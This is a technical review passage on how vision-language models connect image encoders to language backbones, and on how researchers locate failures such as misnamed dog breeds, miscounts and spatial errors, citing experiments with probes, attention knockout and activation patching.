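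Jing and colleagues suggested that this poor match might cause hallucinations, and tested the idea by adding a contrastive loss that pulls each image's tokens towards its caption. When they trained the connector this way before the usual stages, accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects rose from 87.4 to 88.6 percent on the easiest part and fell from 85.1 to 84.6 percent on the hardest. On a new set of questions that require knowledge about people and famous buildings, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 83.9 percent for entities and from 56.8 to 59.4 percent for relations. A closer match to text may have helped the backbone recall facts about what was in the picture, but it did little to stop the model from naming objects that weren't there.

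PORTAL, the connector that Gröger and colleagues calculated without any captions, also suggests that image tokens don't need to start out close to the matching words. The backbone can transform them over many layers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a linear connector joined a frozen encoder to a frozen language model, and the image vectors came to match language features only in the middle and later layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this delay doesn't occur in every language model.

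### The modality gap

The separation between image vectors and text vectors is called the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described it in CLIP, which places images and captions in one shared space. They defined it as the difference between the two centres:

gap = (average image vector) − (average text vector)

CLIP's training pulls each image towards its own caption, but images and captions still occupy separate regions. The gap between these regions has a length of 0.82, in a space where all vectors have length one.

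Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is that deep networks tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions, which they call the cone effect. In a ResNet, an older kind of image network, with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two images' vectors was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, even for the same data, so the vectors from CLIP's two encoders start out apart. The second cause is the contrastive loss, which keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives the loss a larger role, because a gap remained in a simulation that removed the other proposed causes. According to a summary in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), other researchers blame mismatched pairs, too little training or captions that contain less information than the images.

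A gap need not cause errors. If x is an image vector and the same vector g is added to every caption vector y, the score becomes

x·(y + g) = x·y + x·g

The last term is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change the ranking of captions for that image, though scaling the vectors back to length one can change it somewhat. Liang and colleagues improved some of CLIP's results by widening the gap, and they doubt that closing it is desirable. *Decipher the Modality Gap* cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could lower performance.

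LLaVA takes patch features from a layer before this shared space, but its image tokens and word embeddings are separated in a similar way. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that any design with a separate encoder and connector has such a gap at the backbone's input.

Some papers use "modality gap" to mean a difference in accuracy. In *TokenSwap* (2026), accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points when a picture replaced one concept in a written question, and by about 20 points when pictures replaced more concepts. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models also do worse on text shown as an image, largely because they skip the step-by-step reasoning they use for ordinary text. Light fine-tuning on written reasoning removed that difference without changing the architecture. A loss of accuracy therefore does not measure the distance between vectors, and need not result from it.

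### The argument that images and text cannot match

If the separation were only a shift or a rotation, a very simple connector could remove it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers one reason to expect such a simple separation. It proposes that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of Wikipedia images in vision models with those of the captions in language models. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

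Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist however large models become. They start from a condition for a linear map. Let vᵢ be the image vector of concept i, averaged over several pictures, and wᵢ its text vector. A matrix T with Tvᵢ = wᵢ for every concept exists exactly when

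Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

for every choice of numbers aᵢ. If the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", for example, the same must be true of the text vectors, because a linear map preserves sums.

A stricter condition is that every pair of concepts has the same cosine in both sets of vectors. There is then a linear map between the sets that also preserves all distances and angles. If the condition fails, a linear map may still exist, but it can't preserve all distances and angles.

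To test the stricter condition, Gideoni and colleagues compared cosines between pairs of COCO images with cosines between their captions. In one pair, a street with red buses and an old building with a spire had an image cosine of 0.96 but a caption cosine of 0.44. They summarized the differences as

error = √(average of (image cosine − caption cosine)²)

The table gives this error for several pairs of models, divided by the error between two text models.

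| Models compared | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two DINOv3 image encoders | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |

The error is about three times larger between images and text than between two models of the same kind, but this can't be attributed to the difference between images and text alone. The baselines are pairs of closely related models, and the error between the two image encoders in the last row is much larger. The cone effect could explain that row. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between images in CLIP's vision transformer. If the average in DINOv3 is near zero, the two encoders' raw cosines will differ greatly even when the same images are most alike in both.

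Gideoni and colleagues tested the general condition with analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". This analogy holds if queen − king + man lands near the vector for woman. They collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right concept was among the ten nearest more than 75 percent of the time in every text model and less than 45 percent of the time in every vision model. Many of the analogies involve countries, cities or abstract words, which are hard to show in a picture.

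The condition depends on the direction of the map, however, and these results mainly concern the opposite direction from a connector's. A connector maps images to text, so it fails if a sum holds among the image vectors but not among the text vectors. The experiment instead found analogies that hold in text but not in images. In an example from the paper, four concepts have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in another. No linear map leads from the first model to the second, because 4 is four times 1 but (4, 2) is not four times (1, 1). A linear map from the second to the first only has to drop the second number. If images contain details that text leaves out, a connector may be able to discard them in the same way.

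A vision transformer of the usual base size produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the vectors for 746 concepts can all be linearly independent, meaning that their weighted sum is zero only if every aᵢ is zero. An exact linear map to the text vectors then always exists, but it could be just a lookup table that works only for the concepts used to build it. In practice, a connector needs to work for concepts that were missing from its training.

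### Concepts missing from the paired data

Gideoni and colleagues tested this by training models without any paired examples of certain objects. In the small version, they connected a frozen image classifier to a frozen GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained the connector on COCO captions. They removed every pair whose caption named a zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella or toothbrush, and every image that CLIP scored as likely to contain one. The classifier had learned all five as categories.

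The larger version used LLaVA-1.5-7B with 15 held-out concepts, split among three models. LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder had already learned from captions, so the researchers replaced it with an image classifier. They trained the backbone only with LoRA. The table shows how often each model named or retrieved the held-out concept when given a picture of it.

| Model | Without the concepts | With all the data |
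|---|---|---|
| Small model, retrieving text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model, writing captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The encoder could recognize a zebra and the language model could describe one, but the combined model usually failed to connect the two. One LLaVA model described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". The image tokens had carried information about the stripes to the language model, but the model did not link that combination of features to the word "zebra".

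LLaVA's 21.5 percent may overstate how well it generalizes, since stricter filtering of the images roughly halved accuracy on held-out concepts. When about 20 training pairs that spelled the word as "tooth brush" were mistakenly left in, the model recognized toothbrushes much more often, which shows that a few examples can supply a missing link between an image and a word.

### How close a match a model needs

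Real connectors are often nonlinear, so the absence of a linear map wouldn't be conclusive. Gideoni and colleagues reply that no connector can restore information missing from the data, as when a caption includes "green" but not the shade. This doesn't explain the zebra result, since both halves of the model had already learned the concept. Their experiments are better evidence. In the small captioning model, replacing the linear connector with an MLP raised the detection of held-out concepts only from 1.2 to 2.0 percent, and an attention-based connector reached 2.2 percent. A more flexible connector can fit its training examples more closely, but a closer fit doesn't determine where an unseen concept belongs.

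Training the backbone might help more. LLaVA did better than the small models, but it was also larger and trained on more data, which may have included some of the held-out objects. The experiment used LoRA, so it doesn't show what full training of the backbone would do. Most current models start from encoders trained on captions, such as CLIP or SigLIP 2, which already link many objects to words. The failure should be less common in these models, though it could still affect objects that are rare in both sets of captions.

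Other experiments have found some transfer to new concepts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models by how their internal vectors affect the output. For each word or image category, they calculated the direction in a model's vectors that most increases the score for that word or category. They fitted a single rotation between the directions from a language model and those from an image classifier trained without text, using just under 600 category names, and tested it on 120 others.

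The rotation carried over in all 437 pairs of models. Adding the rotated direction for a new category to the image patches multiplied the odds of that category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was 23 percent as strong as that of the classifier's own direction, and 20 percent in the reverse direction. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related categories. The rotation therefore identified the broad category better than the specific one, so a model could still mistake a zebra for a giraffe.

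Murphy and Brostow also applied rotated directions to Qwen3-VL-2B, just before its connector. Adding the "elephant minus dog" direction from a text-only model to the features of a dog photograph made Qwen3-VL-2B report an elephant, and such swaps worked in 87 percent of tests on whole images. Yet ordinary averages of the same patch features showed no detectable similarity to the language models' vectors. A similarity measure can therefore miss a close relationship to language that appears when the features are edited.

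Other work on the Platonic hypothesis also suggests that vision and language models agree only partly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with more images. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of one car may be any other car, but in a large one, a vision model finds a car in the same pose and a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models increasingly agree on which items are related, but much less on the exact distances between them.

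Huh and colleagues had already written that models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information, and suggested that the shared information limits how far they converge. The evidence from Gideoni and colleagues counts against full convergence, but not against this weaker claim. The choice of images or text may not fix the limit. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, separately trained models agree up to a rotation when each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene.

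To look for a link to everyday failures, Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders of the same architecture and measured how far each encoder's neighbours agreed with the language model's. Models with more agreement did better on four tests of known weaknesses, including MMVP and counting legs on altered animals, but agreement had little correlation with scores on two tests of visual reasoning. Twenty-six of the encoders had been fine-tuned for other purposes, some as narrow as detecting watermarks or closed eyes. Such training could both remove general visual information and reduce agreement with the language model, so the correlation doesn't show that increasing agreement would fix the errors.

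A system can work well without this kind of close agreement. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), separately trained image and text models shared more than 30 percent of their neighbours on two sets of captioned photographs. The image and text encoders within CLIP and within SigLIP 2 shared fewer, although both models were trained to match pictures with captions.

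## How the language model reads image tokens

The backbone processes image tokens with the same layers it uses for words. Training on text shaped those layers, and text is a one-dimensional sequence, while an image has rows and columns. Image tokens also usually enter the backbone as vectors with much larger norms than those of word tokens.

### Positions in the sequence

LLaVA-1.5 orders its 576 image tokens row by row, from the top left of the picture to the bottom right, and numbers their positions in sequence, as it does for words. Its backbone uses rotary position embeddings, so each attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are in the sequence. Each row has 24 patches, so a patch is one position away from the patch to its right and 24 away from the patch directly below. The last patch in one row and the first in the next are also one position apart, although they lie at opposite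 edges of the picture. The backbone has to learn the two-dimensional layout in training, with help from the position information that the encoder adds.

Qwen3-VL gives each image token separate position numbers for time, row and column, and each number rotates a different part of the query and key. Two vertically adjacent patches in an image therefore differ by one in row number and have the same column number. For each text token, all three numbers are equal, so text works as it does with a one-dimensional position code.

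Rotary embeddings also tend to lower the attention scores of distant tokens. In LLaVA's numbering, the bottom right patch is next to the question and the top left patch is 576 positions away. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) show attention maps of a LLaVA-style model in which the text attends mostly to the bottom of the picture, and they attribute this to the distance. But the attention moved to the relevant objects after they changed only the length of the image vectors, so position can't be the whole explanation.

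### Which tokens can attend to which

A language model uses a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write it as a matrix M added to the attention scores:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

The mask M is 0 for a token's own position and all earlier ones, and −∞ for later ones, so later positions get an attention weight of zero. The token for the top left patch therefore can't attend to any other patch, while the token for the bottom right patch can attend to all of them. This restriction matters less than it otherwise would because the patches have already exchanged information in both directions inside the encoder.

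The mask also keeps image tokens from attending to a question that comes after them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the image tokens' vectors then depend only on the image, at every layer. The backbone computes the same 576 vectors for the bus photograph whether the user asks about the route number or the colour. The model therefore has to select the relevant detail at the positions of the question and the answer.

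Some models relax the mask; Google's PaliGemma, for example, lets the image tokens and the question attend to each other. A user of an ordinary model can instead put the question before the image, which changes how the model forms its answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 53.2 percent when the question came last, but did not change when it came first. The drop understates how much the answer depends on the question, because the question's content can also reach the answer position through the punctuation and other tokens between them.

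### Mismatched vector lengths

Before each attention step, most current backbones normalise every vector x:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/D)

D is the number of entries in x, and g holds one learned scale for each entry. Doubling x leaves the result unchanged, so only the direction of a token affects what the layer computes from it. The layer then adds its output F to the original vector, which still has its full length:

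h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The size of the update F doesn't depend on the length of h, so adding F turns a long vector less than a short one. If F has length 1 and is at right angles to h, it turns a vector of length 1.08 by 43 degrees and one of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues measured roughly these average lengths for text and image tokens, respectively, at the input of LLaVA-1.5's backbone.

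| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 6 |

*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) had already reported very long vectors, especially among image and other perceptual tokens, but Li and colleagues connected vector length to how quickly vectors change direction from layer to layer. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors changed direction much more slowly than text vectors. The difference was smaller in models with a smaller mismatch in length. Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, is a counterexample. Its image vectors average 64 in length, against 1.4 for text, yet both change at about the same rate.

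Li and colleagues argue that image tokens change too slowly to line up with related words, which weakens the model's attention to the right part of the picture. As a remedy, they added a normalisation layer after the connector, so that image tokens started training at the average length of text embeddings. With a Llama backbone of 3 billion parameters, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0.

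The same change lowered two of five multimodal scores with Qwen2.5-7B. The new layer starts with a scale of around 0.01, which also shrinks the training signal sent back to the connector. After the researchers corrected for this, all five scores were 0.2 to 2.4 points above the unmodified model's. The correction slightly reduced the gain with Llama. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the layer affects training rather than from matching the lengths.

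*OScaR* (2026) found that in some models, the queries, keys and values of image tokens differ in length from those of text tokens even after normalisation.

### When image tokens become readable as words

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used it on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* and found that as image tokens pass through the layers, they increasingly decode to words for what is in their patch. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, tokens from a picture of a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

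The logit lens may itself produce part of this apparent gradual translation from picture to words, because it compares every vector with the output vocabulary, which suits vectors near the end of the model. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared image tokens with words in context. The researchers ran 2.99 million captions through each backbone, stored vectors for the words at eight layers, and looked up the five stored vectors most similar to each image token. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the image patch.

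On average across 15 models and all layers tested, 68 percent of image tokens passed, versus 24 percent for the logit lens and 32 percent for a comparison with the input embeddings. All three methods were judged by the same generous criterion, which also counted a word if it named a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture.

In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, with frozen backbones, most image tokens were already readable at the input. They were often closest to text vectors from layers 8 to 16 rather than the first layers. This would explain why Jing and colleagues found almost no similarity between image tokens and the embeddings of their captions. The finding also weakens the case that slow change is harmful, because tokens that already resemble text from the middle layers may not need to change much.

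Two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, at first scored 33 to 35 percent. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the problem and raised the scores to roughly 50 to 80 percent across layers. They did not test whether readable tokens affect the model's answers, and a backbone can fail to use information that its image tokens contain.

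### How image information reaches the answer

Information about an object stays mostly near the object's patches. Neo and colleagues took 4,318 photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 had correctly identified a small object, and replaced some image tokens with an average token. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, removed the object from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. On a smaller set of specific questions, such as "What is on the bed?", the same replacement made 87 percent of the correct answers wrong. Replacing the few tokens with unusually large norms, which may summarise the whole image, had little effect.

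To trace where this information goes, researchers use attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen pairs of positions by setting M to −∞ for them. Zhang and colleagues applied it to four LLaVA models and about 5,500 questions. In the lower layers, general information moved from the whole image to the question's positions. In the middle layers, information about the relevant objects moved to those same positions. In the higher layers, the combined result moved from the question to the last position, where the answer forms. Consistent with this order, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that blocking access to an object's tokens hurt LLaVA models' performance in the early and middle layers but made little difference in later ones.

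Neo and colleagues had found a more direct route, in which the last position takes object information straight from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that models have both routes. They applied activation patching to Qwen3-VL-4B. They took pairs of images that give different answers to the same question and swapped the vectors at the question's positions. If the answer switches to match the other image, the last position must be relying on the question's vectors. The table gives their results on photographs and shows how blocking each route affects accuracy.

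| Task | Answers that followed the question's vectors | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The model almost always used the direct route to name an object, but blocking that route did not impair its answers, because the question's vectors also contained the object's identity and the model used those instead. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise but kept the question's vectors from the original run, the model still named 82 percent of the objects correctly. Knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, so finding out which connections it normally uses takes a different test, such as swapping vectors.

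The route also depends on the input. When asked for the position of a single object, the model used the direct route for simple coloured shapes but the route through the question for photographs. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's vectors to name objects. All these tests used one-word answers, so longer answers may work differently.

### Why attention weight does not prove use

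Findings on how much attention image tokens get seem to conflict. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the image gets a larger share of attention in deeper layers, though each image token still gets less than each text token. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that attention to the image falls with depth on general tasks but stays high when the model has to read text. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL's attention to the image is highest in the middle layers and declines as the model generates text.

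The studies cover different models and tasks, and they measure attention differently. A study can average attention per token, add it up over the image, or take the strongest value from any of a layer's parallel attention computations. Suppose 576 image tokens get a weight of 0.0005 each and ten question tokens get 0.05 each. Each image token then gets a hundredth of the attention that a question token gets, but the image as a whole gets about 0.29 and the question 0.5.

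An image token with a large attention weight may still contribute nothing specific to the picture. If its value vector is the same in every picture, it adds the same thing for a route 38 bus as for a route 36 bus. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes tokens that come close to this, called "attention sinks", which receive a lot of attention although they are nearly identical across images. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that many image tokens with high weights did not matter for naming the object.

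Attention weights are still informative on average. According to *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026), hiding the image tokens that received the most attention from the text considerably lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance, while hiding those that received the least had little effect.

Low attention doesn't prove that the model is ignoring the image either, since the question's vectors may already hold the visual information needed to answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) by blocking access to the image while Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote its answer. On counting questions, the block had no measurable effect when the model gave only the final number, but it lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. With artificial scenes, blocking access after the model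 had written 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as blocking it almost at once, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect.

The loss disappeared when the prompt included a text description with the colours of the objects to be counted, but not when the description left out the colours. How long a model needs the image therefore depends both on how much the model has written and on whether the text already states the relevant facts.

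### Compensating for weak image features

If the backbone can combine information from many patches, it might repair features that the encoder left incomplete. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with CLIP encoders: LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and BakLLaVA 7B. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, which can be hard to recognise without the rest of the body. The data contained 567 images with 2,840 marked parts.

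The researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens in each marked region and found the rank of the correct word among all the words in the vocabulary. The score is

1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, rank 1 scores 1.0, rank 10 scores 0.78 and rank 100 scores 0.56. Each part gets the score of its highest-scoring patch. Without any intervention, LLaVA-1.5 13B averaged between 0.82 and 0.92 for the seven kinds of animal and person.

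Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the marked part and the rest of the image.

- Blocking it only in the backbone lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder had normally done most of the work already.
- Blocking it in both the encoder and the backbone lowered them sharply.
- Blocking it only in the encoder lowered them much less. In the 13B model they came close to normal, while the two 7B models recovered less.

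The backbone could therefore supply much of the missing context. The 13B model recovered almost completely when the block covered only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but less when it covered the last 12 or 18. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract something the backbone can't replace. But blocking those six as well made almost no further difference, which suggests that the lasting loss comes from blocking layers 7 to 18.

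The experiment also left most of the encoder's processing intact. Patches outside the marked part could still exchange information with one another, so the backbone could use well-formed features from the rest of the animal. Compensating for an encoder that is weak everywhere is harder. The scores also measure how readable the image tokens are, not whether the model answers questions correctly.

### Visual training and text tasks

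Visual training could also change how the backbone handles text. For example, a model trained on many pictures of shapes might get better at geometry problems stated in words. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this with short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time and in shuffled order. The model had to count the rectangles and the trapeziums, either from the program's text or from the finished picture. An answer was correct only if both counts were right.

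Researchers compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo 12B with Pixtral 12B, which Mistral built from it. Each pair shows the backbone before and after visual training. Both multimodal models did well with the picture. Given only the program, they did far worse, and about as well as their text-only counterparts. Giving them three worked examples, with or without step-by-step reasoning, did not change this. LLaVA was not useful for the comparison because it could not do the task even with the picture, scoring 6 percent. From text, it scored 7 percent and its original backbone scored 9 percent.

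Using 12,000 scenes, Singh and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the number of each shape from the backbone's vectors for the program. The probes did better than chance, but no better after visual training than before. A second test, which matched these vectors to DINOv2's vectors for the finished pictures, gave the same result.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors that the original model produced from the picture. The training scenes had at most four shapes and came without counts. After training, the copy counted more accurately from text than the original did, even in scenes with up to eight shapes. Some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of program, which the original model had not had.

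The results cover one artificial task, so they don't rule out benefits elsewhere. They show that a backbone can learn to answer questions about pictures yet not use that ability when the same scene is described in text.

### The cost of updating the backbone

Training the backbone usually improves performance on images, as it did in the connector comparison by Laurençon and colleagues. But the same parameters also process text, so training only on image questions can make the model worse at history or arithmetic without increasing the loss. Freezing the backbone avoids this risk.

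Mixing in text without images puts a price on such damage. If a fraction λ of the training loss comes from text, the total is

L = (1 − λ) L_image + λ L_text

Suppose a change to the parameters lowers the image loss by 0.02 and raises the text loss, which is weighted by λ, by 0.05. With λ = 0, the total loss falls by 0.02, so training favours the change. With λ = 0.5, the total rises by 0.005, so training works against it. Including the text loss protects only the abilities that the text data exercise. LLaVA-1.5 and MM1.5 were both trained partly on text without images.

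Narrow training can weaken a model's other abilities. After the model in *A Failure of Imagination* was fine-tuned only on drawing programs, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in text, fell from 72.5 to 70.1 percent, and its average on common-sense questions fell from 60.3 to 59.1.

The form in which image tokens enter the backbone may also matter. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama, normalising the image tokens raised the post-training score on MMLU, a text-only test, from 45.2 to 53.2. A possible explanation is that long image vectors cause larger changes to the parameters that text also uses. The score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, stayed at 66.0, so the effect was not general.

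Builders can also limit the damage by using a low learning rate or LoRA. Some give image tokens their own parameters inside the backbone, so that learning about images need not change the parameters that process text.

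## Tests that locate a failure in one component

To find out which component causes an error, researchers compare the model's written answer with what a simple readout can recover from the model's internal vectors. An early study, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), trained linear probes on the image features of two open models. It concluded that the features contained enough information to answer simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap, but that the language models failed to turn this information into correct answers. Later studies made the comparison at more points in the pipeline and located the fault at different points for different tasks.

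### Probes after each component

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) put linear probes after the encoder, the connector and the backbone of several open models. They averaged all the vectors for an image into one after the encoder and the connector, and averaged the vectors of the output tokens after the backbone. They also gave the models each task as a multiple-choice question. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B in percent.

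| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Backbone probe | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 6.7 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 6.7 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

The first two rows are averages over two datasets with 15 categories each. For everyday objects, accuracy falls only slightly across the stages. For breeds and species, a probe on the connector's output is usually right, but the model's answer is usually wrong. A larger backbone closed only part of this gap. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0 percent of the dog breeds correctly with a 7B backbone and 49.4 percent with a 34B one, while the connector probe scored about 87 percent for both.

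The backbone probe provides little information beyond the written answers. It uses the vectors of the words the model produces, so it mostly recovers the same wrong answer, and it doesn't show that information about the breed disappeared from the backbone's image tokens. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examined vectors at the image positions instead and found that information useful for outlining objects increased through the first two-thirds of the backbone and then dropped steeply.

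### Why models miss dog breeds

The dog probe had an advantage over the model because it trained on 1,500 photographs labeled with the correct breed, about 100 per breed. As a control, Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy on dog breeds fell to about 5 percent. This shows that a probe can't succeed without a real relation between features and labels, but it doesn't remove the advantage of training on correct labels.

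The same study also tested CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, without a trained probe, which removes most of that advantage. CLIP compared each picture with short captions that each named a breed or species, and it chose the right one 77.5 percent of the time. A probe on CLIP's features was right 94.5 percent of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 was right 27.3 percent of the time. The probe's training labels may explain the 17-point gap between the probe and CLIP's own matching, but they can't explain the 50-point gap between CLIP's matching and LLaVA-1.5.

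CLIP learned the names of dog breeds through its text encoder. LLaVA doesn't use that encoder, so it has to learn from its own training data which image features go with which names. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's instruction examples, about 1,100, concern dog breeds. They therefore blame the joint training of the connector and the backbone, and cite earlier work in which language models given no images were good at telling such categories apart.

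They did not test this explanation by adding more examples of breeds, but it fits the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, in which a LLaVA model trained without zebras called one a striped giraffe. It also fits *VLMs Need Words* (2026), which reports that models do much better on visual comparisons when the things they compare have names. Probes found enough information in the features whether or not the things had names. Teaching the models invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap, but training them directly on the comparison worked better still, so names are only one way to make the features usable.

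### Counting

Counting accuracy drops less, from 94.0 percent after the connector to 81.0 percent in the written answer. The probes' training could explain the whole drop, because they were trained on 21,600 labelled scenes from the same generated dataset as the test scenes. Without a trained probe, CLIP matched only 49.0 percent of the scenes with the right number, far fewer than LLaVA-1.5 did.

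Whether a model counts worse than its own encoder depends on how one tests the encoder. *Blinded by Language* reports that multimodal models score 10 to 15 percent lower than their encoders on recognizing objects but higher on counting and relations. It attributes part of the recognition deficit to grading, which can mark a free-text answer wrong solely because of its format.

BLIP-2 provides stronger evidence of a failure after the connector. A probe on the connector's output gave the correct count in 95.3 percent of scenes, but the model's written answers were correct only 25.0 percent of the time, which is chance level. InstructBLIP, its instruction-tuned successor, had almost the same probe score, 95.6 percent, but answered 82.0 percent correctly. The two models have different backbones, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole improvement.

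### Left, right, above and below

The models' written answers are more accurate than the probes on spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 63.0 percent correctly and the 13B version 74.0 percent, while the probes on their encoders scored about 50 percent. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about how the objects are arranged. They point out that only 0.2 percent of LAION-2B, a large caption collection used to train encoders of this type, concerns spatial arrangement, compared with about 35 percent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data.

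The written answers contradict this conclusion, at least for LLaVA-1.5. Everything the backbone receives about the picture comes from the encoder, and LLaVA's language model scored only 25.6 percent without a picture. If the 13B model knows the answer in a share s of the scenes and guesses among four options in the rest, then

0.74 = s + (1 − s)/4

which gives s = 0.65. The encoder's features must therefore reveal the arrangement in about two-thirds of the scenes, and the probe missed it in many of them.

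Averaging probably hid it. Suppose each patch vector were simply the sum of a vector for its object and a vector for its position. A scene with a dog on the left and a cat on the right would then give

(dog + left) + (cat + right) = (cat + left) + (dog + right)

so swapping the animals would leave the average unchanged. The average would still show that the animals are side by side rather than one above the other. A probe could rule out two of the four answers and guess between the others, for a score of 50 percent. Real features are more complicated than this, but the encoder probes for all the models scored between 47.0 and 50.5 percent.

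The probe also doesn't receive the question. "Where is the dog relative to the cat?" and "Where is the cat relative to the dog?" have opposite answers for the same picture. If the questions name the objects in random order, a probe can't score above 50 percent, even with a perfect description of the picture. The only score clearly above 50 percent was 57.0 percent, from InstructBLIP's connector, which can take the question as an extra input.

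The backbone has neither limitation, because it receives the question and can combine separate image tokens, as it did for parts of animals in the experiments by Takishita and colleagues. Still, LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered only 37.6 percent of the spatial questions correctly, and the probes can't show whether its encoder or a later part caused the errors.

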